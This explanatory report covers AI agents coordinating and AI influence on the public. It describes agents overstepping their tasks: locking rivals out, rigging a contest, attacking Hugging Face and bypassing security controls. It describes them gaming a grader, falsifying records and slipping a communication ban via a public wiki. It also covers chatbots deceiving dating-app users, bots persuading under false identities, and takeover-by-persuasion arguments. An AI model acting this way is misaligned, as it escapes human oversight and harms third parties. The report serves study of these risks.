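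More messages can also mean more waste. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes a run in which 45% of replies achieved nothing, many of them from an idle agent congratulating another. In another run, three agents all claimed the same task and each did it differently. Copies that think alike also have trouble dividing up work. Anthropic found that 18 of 30 identical agents gave their separate copies of a project exactly the same name.

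Errors travel through the same channels as useful information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 29,000 runs in which researchers introduced faults into messages between agents. Of the failures, 21% gave no immediate sign. Teams without a hierarchy still completed 53% of their tasks, because correct information could reach agents by another path, while teams arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3%. Extra links between agents can therefore limit the damage from an honest mistake, although links also let cheating spread.

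Agents also had difficulty pooling knowledge. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision such as whom to hire. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong choice, and the right one depended on facts that only individual agents knew. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. Groups built on most models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, because agents kept their own facts to themselves or gave way to the apparent consensus. Groups built on the more capable Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. This partly supports the sceptic, since being able to communicate was of little use until the agents were intelligent enough to do it well.

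Working together already helps agents when the task is easy to divide. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, a task that would also be useful to an attacker. The agents shared a forum, where they reviewed one another's findings. Using the Mythos Preview model, they found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as much computation. About half of the flaws found by the agents with a forum were in places the separate agents had not been told to search, and for the rest the two methods were about equally efficient. But the agents with a forum also built tools and began to specialise, and the two groups had only 12 flaws in common.

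### Fights that end in a truce

Anthropic also gave three copies of a model conflicting tasks without telling them about the conflict. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, on a machine they shared. Each copy soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work.

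Some of these fights ended when the agents explained their conflicting instructions to each other. They then apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to decide. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or were never settled. The older models could also leave messages, so the outcomes differed because of whether the agents considered what the others wanted. Some Mythos agents locked out their rivals before making peace.

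The agents sometimes made peace in ways their users did not want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest between the three programming languages and let the winner keep the program. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that seemed neutral but Rust would probably win. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the jobs their users had assigned them.

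## Recorded cases of AI agents organising among themselves

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack anyone or to work together. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were behind the attack until a week after it ended. It had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they found one another through a shared service for downloading software and used it as a message board. In the experiments on cheating and price-fixing, by contrast, researchers had set up the communication channel.

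Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what the agents did. They studied the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

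### A request for help

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of hidden data as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw does not lead to the data. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that none of its models has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore almost 50 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed.

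The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task concluded that it could not succeed and posted a request for ideas. The agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after the program it had to attack. Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Other agents had been using a different improvised board since that afternoon, so at least two groups had the idea of a shared board independently.

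Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They spent the next few days trying to learn how this grader worked and how to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers. The agents had spread the false belief through the board along with useful findings, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of their effort to fool the grader.

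Questions and requests were very common on the first evening, but agents soon turned to sharing what they had found. Of the roughly 75,000 messages and files that Wijk and colleagues could classify, half passed on information or ideas, a quarter were requests, and about 5% coordinated who would do what. A few agents traded favours, but most gave their findings away. This is less surprising in light of game theory, because one agent's success on its test took nothing from the others, so agents had little reason to mislead or doubt one another.

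### Coordinators, holds and vetoes

Ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task arrived on the board. It had a much larger budget, so it could run for longer. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The second agent decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% two days later, as other coordinators emerged.

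Agents that took on this coordinator's assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. The coordinator was influential, but it never controlled the board, and most assignments came from elsewhere.

The agents also made rules for the things they shared. An agent could claim ownership of a file or a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

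The rules did not always work this well. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another asked everyone to hold off, but someone overwrote its work anyway. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

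A public board should make coordination easier than private messages do, because each agent knows that the others can read the same post. But by the second evening the message list had reached 14 megabytes, and an agent could no longer assume that anyone had seen its posts. Two agents independently thought of giving themselves personal mailboxes. Nobody wrote to the first agent's mailbox, but other agents copied the second agent's idea.

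### Experiments that an agent might not survive

An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never sees how the grader handles that answer. Agents on the board could get around this by arranging for information to reach the others after their own submission. The agent that arranged this gained nothing from it and risked failing its own task if it made a mistake. In other experiments, agents tried to shut down the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If none did, they would almost certainly fail.

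The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents that had little budget left and persuade them to run such experiments. One agent had promised to take part but then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent had no score left to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should "please honor commit". The agent decided to go ahead, although Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did. Promises had also influenced the students in Amsterdam who played a prisoner's dilemma after talking.

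These sacrifices were often smaller than they look, because many recruits had already seen the answer to their task by forbidden means and believed the grader would disqualify them for it. One of them reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". The agent that first thought of sending back information about the grader set up a program to do this, but deleted it minutes before submitting because it did not want to endanger its result.

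Still, because its members could warn each other, the group could learn from failures that would have taught a lone agent nothing. Early on 9 July, an agent volunteered for a test that might crash it beyond recovery and promised to report back. When ten minutes passed without a report, the others concluded that it was gone and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

The board's research was a collective action problem, since each agent could have left the risky and time-consuming work to others and used what they found. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents doing this. One possible reason is that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, though the published excerpts do not show the agents reasoning this way. *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, an essay on the incident, suggests that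 the agents came to see themselves as parts of a group, perhaps because developers train models to work with subagents, helpers that take on parts of a task.

The agents' reasoning provides only modest evidence of group loyalty. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, but most seem to have expected some benefit for themselves.

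### How the attack spread

On 10 July, an agent following up a request from the board found working Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release private data. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon took part, some perhaps only briefly. The agents hoped to find records of earlier tests that would reveal how the grader worked, but many had no clear idea how the attack would help.

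Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One noted this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Vaid's experiments, too, agents were far more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it. In the roughly 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. By contrast, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind run in which 24 of 100 agents refused to cheat and protested when others did, some through a feedback channel to the organisers.

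Agents on the board occasionally restrained one another. One agent had gained access to someone else's email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They got past security controls at both companies, and some falsified small parts of their own records. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time, and the investigators don't know why. The agents that stopped included all eleven that the investigators' AI system had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity had already fallen steeply when Hugging Face shut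 out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### What one agent could have done

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long time to work. The clearest example is the experiments that ended an agent's run. The researchers are less sure about the other results, because nobody gave a lone agent the same problems. The agents never found a general way past the grader, which was their main aim, and some of their coordination may have distracted them from it.

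The evidence that communication mattered is weaker for the break-in itself. OpenAI attributes the main chain of steps to a single instance of its research model. Wijk and colleagues describe at least two agents making the decisive discoveries, one that found the credentials and the first way in, and another that later ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. On either account, very few agents did the hardest parts. In May, before this board existed, an agent used a publicly exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a file it needed. A sceptic could argue that one capable agent might have broken in alone, and that the board mainly affected how many others followed and how quickly they spread through the company's systems.

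A comparison with agents that never found the board would help to settle this. There were plenty of them among the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but OpenAI selected the transcripts for the investigators by searching for signs of the attack or of the board. The investigators could therefore learn little from them about what isolated agents with the same tasks did.

The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they left most of it to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out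 that it misled them. Simple counts, such as the number of messages, are more reliable than descriptions of motives or teamwork.

### A habit from training

OpenAI reports that the agents began leaving each other messages on 12 May, during training, when one needed a file it could not reach and guessed that another might have it. It left a note in the shared software service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own.

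OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It trains its leading models to divide up work through an official messaging tool, and it believes the habit of collaborating carried over to situations where that tool was switched off. Agents that improvised a channel sometimes did better on their tasks, so training then rewarded the behaviour. In one training run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

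On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents that were using the software service as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI replaced it on 6 July, which erased all the messages, and restarted its tests the next day. By the evening of 8 July, the agents had built two new boards. The tendency to look for other agents was by then part of the model, so deleting the messages had not removed it.

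### An old German wiki

Another group of OpenAI's agents organised on the public internet. Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and three co-authors reported this on 4 September 2026 in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, mostly on DSEWiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used 3,700 different names and that OpenAI later confirmed they were its own.

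These agents had to look up facts on the web under time limits. A task usually consisted of five questions. In one example, the agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, and very little time for the later questions. OpenAI had intended the agents only to read the web, but they found a way to write to it.

None of these tasks seems to have been impossible, but they were much easier for an agent that knew what was coming. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a commentary on the case, quotes a post in which an agent working on American employment figures listed the four states its questions had covered so far and asked any agent that was further ahead to add the next ones. Another agent warned others to post what they knew before giving their last answer, because the session would end as soon as they gave it. As on the other board, agents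 with only a short time to run were leaving information for later agents.

The agents' first posts, from 24 May, were lists of useful links. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that they began to address one another directly on 16 June and made about 13,000 edits in the following week. One agent posted a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another reported having used it. In June the site's moderator began deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) quotes an agent that noticed this and pointed the others to a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

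It is unclear how so many agents ended up at such an obscure site. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model which wiki to use, so that later agents could go straight to it. The noze commentary compares the wiki to one of Schelling's focal points, like Grand Central Station. DSEWiki is not famous, but copies of one model that all search for a site with the same unusual property could easily pick the same one. Only OpenAI could check, because Von Arx and colleagues could see the posts but not the agents' reasoning.

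The known harm was slight compared with that of the attack on Hugging Face. Agents cheated on a test, and a volunteer had to clean up after them. The two cases came about in similar ways, and most of the difference in harm seems to come from what the agents were trying to do. Sharing a password can endanger people in a way that sharing an answer about employment in West Virginia does not.

### Moltbook

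Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, was the best place to look for evidence that contact alone makes agents organise. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. By then they were publishing nearly 43,000 posts a day, about three times the daily traffic on the board behind the Hugging Face attack. The posts were spread across more than 2,200 communities, on subjects including philosophy and consciousness.

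The talk on Moltbook led to little clearly identifiable joint action by agents. Part of the difficulty is knowing who was speaking, because people owned the agents and could tell them what to post, and some people posed as agents. Four accounts wrote 32% of comments, about 12 seconds apart, which looks more like a few people running bots than a society of agents. A post about agents plotting together was therefore poor evidence that any agents were doing so.

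Conversations on Moltbook also faded quickly. An opening post's influence halved in less than one step of replies, whether the post seemed to come from a person or an agent. On OpenAI's improvised board, agents spent days building on one another's files and test results. They sent about 60 messages each in five days, while the average registered agent on Moltbook posted about once every three or four days.

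### Conditions under which agents organised

| | Board behind the Hugging Face attack | German wiki | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | Passing the same test | Answering the same kinds of questions | None |
| Obstacle | Many impossible tasks | Very short deadlines | None in particular |
| How long agents ran | Up to several days | About an hour | Varied by owner |
| Numbers | About 1,200 agents | 3,700 names | Over 150,000 registered |
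| Lasting record | Yes | Yes, until the moderator deleted pages | Yes |
| What came of it | Division of labour and a joint attack | Pooled answers and techniques | Much talk, little clear joint action |

Moltbook had by far the most agents, and its posts stayed up for others to read, so large numbers and a lasting record are not enough by themselves for agents to organise. A record does seem to matter when each agent runs only briefly, since the wiki agents lasted about an hour each and could hardly have pooled their answers without one. Agents can also organise without facing impossible tasks, as the wiki agents' tasks were difficult but could be completed.

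The most obvious difference between the two organised groups and Moltbook is that the agents in each group shared a goal. They wanted the same kind of information, and one agent's success did not harm the others. But both groups also came from the same company at about the same time, and their agents may have learned the same habits in training. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations. The sample is also biased, because agents that shared a goal and never organised would not have made the news.

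Differences among OpenAI's agents are better evidence, because these agents had much more in common. Agents with unsolved tasks joined the board far more often than others, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the longer they could work. Both facts fit the idea that persistence on a hopeless task drives agents to look for help, but agents with more time may also have had more chances to come across the board.

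The wiki agents stayed in touch for weeks without developing anything like the other board's coordinators and recruiters, at least in the posts that researchers have described. They may not have needed such roles, because an agent can use a stranger's answer without agreeing on who does what, while building and testing complicated software takes several roles. The longer-running agents on the other board could also remember who was responsible for what and follow a project through.

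OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for these agents' ExploitGym tests to measure the models' full abilities. It reports that in a later evaluation, models running with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software were over 100 times less likely to compromise the infrastructure around them. This is reassuring about ordinary use of ChatGPT, but less so about the training and testing that companies do before a release, when many copies of a model work on similar problems at once.

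Other groups of agents may have gone unnoticed. Fortune (2026) quotes Cormac Slade Byrd, one of Von Arx's co-authors, as saying that the agents "tried a variety of venues" for communicating. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds consist of a handful of posts, and many are unconfirmed. The volunteers have not yet linked most of the new sites to any company. If some of the agents belong to other developers, OpenAI's training methods would be a less convincing explanation for why agents organise.

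## Recorded cases of AI systems influencing the public

People in the persuasion experiments knew they were taking part in a study, and they lost almost nothing by changing their minds. Outside the laboratory, people scroll past messages that bore them, and fraud victims lose their savings. Moderators, rival campaigns and the companies that run the models also try to stop the persuader. Records of real cases cover these conditions, but they seldom include a comparison group, and many come from AI companies describing misuse of their own products.

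### Seventy newspapers with hardly any readers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic traced one to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that seems to have written for whoever paid. The agency had Claude write articles for about 70 invented news sites, or rewrite real news with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X helped promote them.

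Few real people seem to have noticed the operation. Anthropic placed it in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content that stays in a single community on one platform, to six. Anthropic gave its highest rating for any of these operations, Category Four, to a Russian-run effort that used Claude to prepare material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic. The station could broadcast the material daily to its existing listeners.

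AI makes text very easy to produce, but whoever posts it still needs an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who generated seven Russian posts from a single ChatGPT prompt, six of which then appeared on six different X accounts. The most successful post got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827. The case comes close to an experiment because the same model wrote both posts in response to the same prompt, so the difference in views probably had little to do with the quality of the writing.

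Other campaigns did little better. Two from China, which used ChatGPT to criticise American data centres and tariffs, stayed in Category One, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). A Russian group built a fake think tank, filled its website with plagiarised research and used ChatGPT to advertise it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the group's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but that its posts elsewhere got few views. Google likewise reported in 2026 that AI had not given influence campaigns any "breakthrough capabilities".

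These companies may be underestimating the danger, because they can describe only the operations they catch. Anthropic often bans accounts while an operation is still preparing its material, which may be why some campaigns lacked an audience. Propagandists who run freely available models on their own computers never appear in its records. The Breakout Scale also measures how far content travels, not whether it changes anyone's mind, so a widely ridiculed post could get a high rating.

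Most of these operations also used AI to write for broadcast, although conversation worked best in the experiments. An exception was an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group in exile. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then hold political conversations with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Nobody has reported whether the conversations changed their views.

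### Dating apps full of invented people

Fraud depends less on a large audience. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them mostly with characters played by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. After a limited number of messages, users had to buy more with in-app coins.

Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, almost two per second. To send as many, the studio would have needed about 350 employees, each writing one message a minute for eight hours a day. Claude was instructed never to admit to being automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move each conversation through fixed stages. Some users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and in a few cases Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

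Because conversation alone was not convincing enough, the studio paid real people to do things Claude couldn't, such as appear on live video. About one profile in four belonged to one of these people. The software also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

Anthropic counted the people who talked to the characters, but it doesn't say how many paid or how much they lost. OpenAI thinks a different romance scam, run from Cambodia, probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' notes suggest they made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining led them to a flirtatious AI receptionist. Human scammers then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men to pay for a series of "tasks".

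Romance fraud is much older than AI, so not all of these losses are due to AI. A gang without ChatGPT might have cheated many of the same men, perhaps more slowly and only in languages its members spoke. Investigators would need to know how much similar gangs earned without AI to estimate how much it added to the losses.

### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American political groups spent far more than these covert operators. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 election cycle, which implies a 2024 total of less than about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the ads. AI-generated ads were still a small part of campaign advertising. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* reports that spending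 on ads for House, Senate and governors' races had reached just under $3 billion by 9 August, three months before the election.

Many viewers had no way of knowing that campaigns had used AI to make the ads. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reports that the Wesleyan researchers had found 220 at least partly AI-generated ads by mid-October. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the lack of disclosure on a patchwork of state laws. In Texas, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six ads mocking the Senate candidate James Talarico. PolitiFact describes one that shows a lifelike Talarico in an invented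 scene, proclaiming that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist".

None of these totals measures votes. Before the election, FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* warned of growing evidence that such ads could backfire, partly because Americans distrust AI. But viewers can hold AI against a candidate only if they notice it, and most of the videos had no label. Comparing places that saw many of the ads with places that saw few wouldn't reliably show their effect on votes, because campaigns advertise most where a race is close. Nearly all the ads also came from one side, so it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of extra Republican advertising.

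There is some reason to expect AI-generated campaign videos to have only a small effect on votes. Earlier experiments found that campaign contact hardly changes votes in general elections, and an AI-generated video, like other video ads, can't answer a viewer's objections. AI mainly makes such ads cheaper to produce and makes it easier to show an opponent doing something he never did. A convincing fake scene could still do more damage than an ordinary attack ad, particularly if it appears too late for the opponent to respond.

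### Bots on a debating forum

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its writer a "delta". The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that AI-run accounts posted 1,783 comments there over about four months and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

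The researchers compared three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. Personalised replies also used a profile of the poster, including age, sex and politics, which a second model had guessed from the person's earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. By the researchers' count, the personalised replies succeeded 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with about 3% for human users. The bots' rates are higher than one in 13, probably because the bots often commented several times in the same discussion. Personalising the replies made almost no difference, as in the British experiments.

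The bots also used false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists some of them, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A reader may defer to a rape survivor on the subject of rape without finding the argument any better. We can't tell how many of the deltas the bots would have won without these identities.

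The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, after it had ended. Critics objected mainly that the researchers had not asked users for consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but issued a warning to the principal investigator. Reddit made formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

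The researchers withdrew the ChangeMyView study because of ethical concerns, and no one had shown its results to be wrong. But without a full publication, other researchers can't properly check its comparison of the bots with human users. That comparison may also overstate how persuasive the bots were, because many people on the forum write quick comments without much effort. ChangeMyView users also come looking for reasons to change their minds, unlike most voters who see a stranger's post about immigration.

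### Delusions that users passed on

The bots on Reddit had instructions to persuade. Chatbots can also influence people when nobody intends it, as LaMDA did with the Google engineer Blake Lemoine. In some later cases, the user then spread the chatbot's claims.

In August 2025, the New York Times reported on Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto. He had asked ChatGPT about the number pi, and over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation it convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the internet's encryption. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him. At its urging, he sent warnings to security experts and government agencies. He began to realize he was deluded after he described his discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

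A month later, the writer Adele Lopez published a collection of stranger cases on the forum LessWrong. Users were posting manifestos their chatbots had written about spirals, awakening and AI rights. Some also posted texts meant to bring out the same personality in other people's chatbots. Many of the cases began in the spring of 2025 and involved GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. Lopez called these personalities parasitic because they seemed to spread by getting people to post on their behalf.

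GPT-4o also had defenders who showed no sign of delusion. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend or a writing partner, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT the following month. Users organised petitions and posted under the slogan "keep4o", but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. It had said that only 0.1% of its users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, which could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

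Users' attachment to GPT-4o, their campaigns to keep it and OpenAI's reversal in 2025 are well documented. Some observers go further and say that the model recruited people to defend it. If they mean that GPT-4o urged users to protest in order to avoid being shut down, the claim would require evidence from many conversations that it did so more often than other models. Appeals that users wrote with its help are weak evidence, since a chatbot will usually help with a petition on any subject.

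Or it could mean only that training produced a model people wanted to defend, an explanation with better evidence behind it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and explained that it had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to win loyalty too, even if it has no plan to. People also campaign for products that can't talk. After Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, it received hundreds of thousands of complaints and brought back the old version within three months.

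### Whether humanlike talk lowers people's guard

Peter, Riemer and West (2025) offer a more general explanation for such attachments in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*. They argue that language models are now often better than people at writing persuasively and with apparent empathy, and at working out what a user is like. In *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (University of Sydney, 2025), they call the appeal of these humanlike qualities "anthropomorphic seduction". Users forget that they are talking to a machine, come to trust it and tell it personal things, which it can then use to influence them. One of their examples is a trusted AI companion that casually recommends a product.

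Peter and colleagues think a label saying "this is an AI" would help but not be enough, so they also propose rating chatbots for how humanlike they are, much as films carry age ratings. Kara, writing for an AI ethics institute in Munich, gives a reason why a label would not be enough: people's social instincts keep working even when they know the machine is only code. The users who mourned GPT-4o, for example, knew it was a program.

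Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, in *All Too Human?*, share the concern about emotional attachment but note that the effects of humanlike AI are often benign. A friendly manner can make a tutor or legal adviser easier to use, as Peter and colleagues also accept.

The experiments on political persuasion are a bigger problem for the argument. If people lowered their guard because an AI sounded human, the number of factual claims should not have mattered so much. An essay by Peter and colleagues, published by the University of Sydney, also cites research in which the older Claude 3 was most persuasive when it could make things up, but the later British experiments found no such advantage.

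Both accounts may be right about different stages of influence. People rarely choose to discuss basic income with a chatbot for ten minutes, but they may talk for months to one they like. A humanlike manner could matter mostly because it keeps people in the conversation, while the information does more to determine what they believe. In romance fraud, the victim's false belief is about the relationship itself, so the manner probably matters much more.

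### Small effects on a billion people

Researchers have not measured a large effect of AI on public opinion in the field. But more than a billion people use these systems, so even a small effect could matter. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represented about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Some people in any large population are psychotic or manic, so these figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the signs OpenAI observed.

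Effects of this size are also very hard to detect. The estimated effect of the hidden campaign on basic income was a shift of 1% of votes, which could decide a close election but was too small for that study to detect. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in an evenly split vote requires about 39,000 people in each of two groups. Few universities can afford a study that large, but an AI company could enrol that many users in a day.

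During the 2010 American congressional elections, Facebook randomly varied whether 61 million users saw a reminder to vote, and researchers compared the groups using public voting records. They estimated that the reminder produced about 340,000 extra votes, although its effect on any one person was tiny. An AI company could run a similar experiment by randomly giving some consenting users a less flattering or less talkative version of its chatbot and tracking their opinions for a year. OpenAI could also have compared GPT-4o's most devoted users before and after it retired the model.

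Measuring the effects of influence operations and fraud requires records that no single organisation has. AI companies know which posts their models wrote, while social media companies know who saw them and what those people did next. In the dating scam, Anthropic could count the people who talked to the fake daters, but only app stores, payment firms and banks can tell how many of them paid.

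## Arguments about AI systems more capable than today's

Nobody can experiment on an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so people who argue about more capable systems have to combine evidence from present ones with guesses about which trends will continue. They can agree on the evidence and still reach opposite conclusions. Much of the debate has taken place on internet forums, where writers often call their own posts speculation.

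### Talking its way to power

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, social manipulation, hacking, developing technology and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, the AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wants. Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world. An AI could also use one ability to gain another. For example, an AI that was good at AI research but bad with people might build social skills for itself.

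Persuasive technology could also change who holds power without an AI that, like Bostrom's, has its own plan. In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Kokotajlo (2020) imagines political and religious movements using AI to keep their members and win new ones. Some tools would talk to people directly, while a "coach" would read a conversation and suggest what its user should say next. He expects the tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, but small advantages can compound. If a movement's ideas spread 10% faster than a rival's in each round of recruitment, they will have spread about 2.6 times as far after ten rounds. Kokotajlo gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools would matter more than the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

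In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, tried to define degrees of AI persuasiveness. In her most demanding test, a person knows that the AI may be lying and can fake videos, and talks to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is an even chance that the person will then trust it above all other sources for the next few days. Barnes thought there was a 15% chance that this would become possible well before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave a 30% chance to an AI companion with as much influence as a charismatic, opinionated partner, and 30% to an assistant that people rely on for advice and news. She called these numbers "very made-up".

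Barnes argued that persuasion suits machine learning because feedback is cheap. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay people to hold 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI and report their opinions afterwards. She also argued that an AI doesn't have to change someone's mind for good if it can persuade them to come back before the effect wears off.

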